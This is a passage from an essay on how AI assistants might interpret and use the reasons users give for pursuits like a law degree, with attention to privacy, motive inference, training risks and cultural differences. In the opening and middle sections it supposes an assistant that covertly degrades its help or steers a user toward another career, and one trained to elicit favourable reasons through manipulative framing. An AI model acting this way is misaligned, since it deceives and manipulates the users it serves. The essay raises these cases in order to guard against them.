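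But letting him reject an assistant's advice doesn't protect him from being steered without knowing it. An assistant that has decided law is bad for him might write a slightly worse plan or keep mentioning nursing. So an assistant's doubts should never reduce the quality of the help he asked for. Developers could test for this by giving an assistant the same request with different reasons and comparing the plans.

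Privacy is a more difficult problem. While asking about an essay at one in the morning, the student might mention that his father hasn't spoken to his brother since the brother dropped out of medical school. That may reveal more about his motives than any questionnaire could, but he didn't offer it for analysis. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews beforehand how it will use their answers, whereas the student may not know that an assistant could keep his remark.

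Some systems go further and infer motives that people never mention. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one that looks for patterns in records such as chat logs and screenshots. They argue for it partly because people often struggle to describe their own motives. Raters scored its conclusions higher for depth than those of an earlier method (1.17 compared with −0.37, on a scale from −3 to 3) but slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). A version of the system also observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days. When an AI agent used its conclusions, the agent proposed actions that met those people's underlying needs better and were just as useful immediately.

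Such inferences could help someone who can't explain what they want. But a deep conclusion about a person is more intrusive than a shallow one, and if it's wrong, it can do more harm because it sounds perceptive. A record of what makes people feel guilty could also be useful to anyone who wants to sell them something.

The safest rule is probably for the assistant to use a remark like the student's about his brother only in the conversation where he made it, unless he agrees to let the assistant keep it. He should be able to see and delete anything the assistant keeps. The assistant also shouldn't search his other records for motives unless he asks it to. These limits give up some of the benefits Zhao and colleagues found, but the student can always choose to tell the assistant more.

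### Using reasons and training on them

If an assistant uses a stated reason only within a conversation, the user can correct a misunderstanding, and a mistake affects only that user. If developers train the assistant on users' reasons, a mistake could affect everyone who uses it, and no single user would be able to notice it.

Jin and colleagues tested both uses. Giving models people's private notes as context improved predictions of what those people would do next by 41.7 per cent. Training on replies rewritten in light of the notes raised a model's win rate, the share of comparisons that its answers won, by 25.6 per cent. Neither figure measures whether anyone was better off. Even the training rewarded better answers to people's thoughts rather than improvements in the thoughts themselves. The models also couldn't see people's notes while talking to them.

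Rewarding an assistant for the reasons users give would be riskier, because it could learn to elicit whichever reasons score well. It might not need to ask a question to do this. For example, if it began every session by telling a student that he was one step closer to being a happy lawyer, he might become more confident that practicing law would make him happy, even though nobody had checked whether it would.

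Developers could reduce this danger by collecting reasons separately, before the assistant has said anything about the pursuit. But a student who has used an assistant for a year may have picked up its way of talking about his motives, and would repeat it in a separate survey.

Users may also learn what to say without any training. Suppose students discover that an assistant gives more generous help to people who say they love their subject. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 could mean that 60 per cent of students for whom law is good say this, and 40 per cent of the rest. If half of the students who would not have said this learn to say it, the figures rise to 80 and 70 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 1.14. With even prior odds, the chance that law is good for a student who gives this reason falls from 60 to 53 per cent.

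The best protection against misstated reasons is to give people nothing to gain from citing one reason rather than another. A pianist who cites guilt should get as good a practice schedule as one who cites love, though the assistant might ask them different questions. Bhatia and colleagues similarly think people on the Reddit forum have little reason to misdescribe their dilemmas, because they are anonymous and would get worse advice if they did. Users of an assistant are in much the same position, as long as it uses their reasons only to tailor its help to them. They may still want to look good to it.

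### Where duty is the ordinary answer

In some families, almost anyone would say "my parents worked hard for this" about a degree, including people who love their studies. An assistant that treated this remark as a sign of pressure would misread the evidence and could insult them.

Suppose that in one country, 20 per cent of students whose degree is good for them cite duty to their parents, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. The ratio is 0.5, so hearing this reason lowers the chance that a student's degree is good for them from, say, 50 per cent to 33 per cent. In another country, where nearly everyone talks this way, the figures might be 70 and 75 per cent. The ratio is about 0.93, and the chance falls only to 48 per cent, so the same reason is very weak evidence about whether the degree is good for the student. These figures are invented too, but they show how an assistant could go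 wrong by applying one country's ratio everywhere.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries from facts such as their age, health and employment. The models did better in some countries than in others, which is some evidence that their understanding of well-being varies by place. The study didn't look at reasons for pursuits, so it doesn't show whether models misinterpret duty in particular. To find out, researchers would have to collect people's reasons and measure their welfare in many countries.

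Until they do, an assistant can learn more by comparing a person's reasons for different pursuits than by comparing him with an average student from somewhere else. If the law student mentions his parents whenever he explains why he does something, including playing the football he obviously loves, there is little reason to worry when he mentions them in connection with law. It may be a warning if he mentions them only when he talks about law. The assistant could also ask whether he is glad to be doing this for them. Many people are proud to keep a promise to their parents, and someone who says so may be pursuing something he values himself. There is more reason for concern if a student says he never had a choice, wherever he lives.
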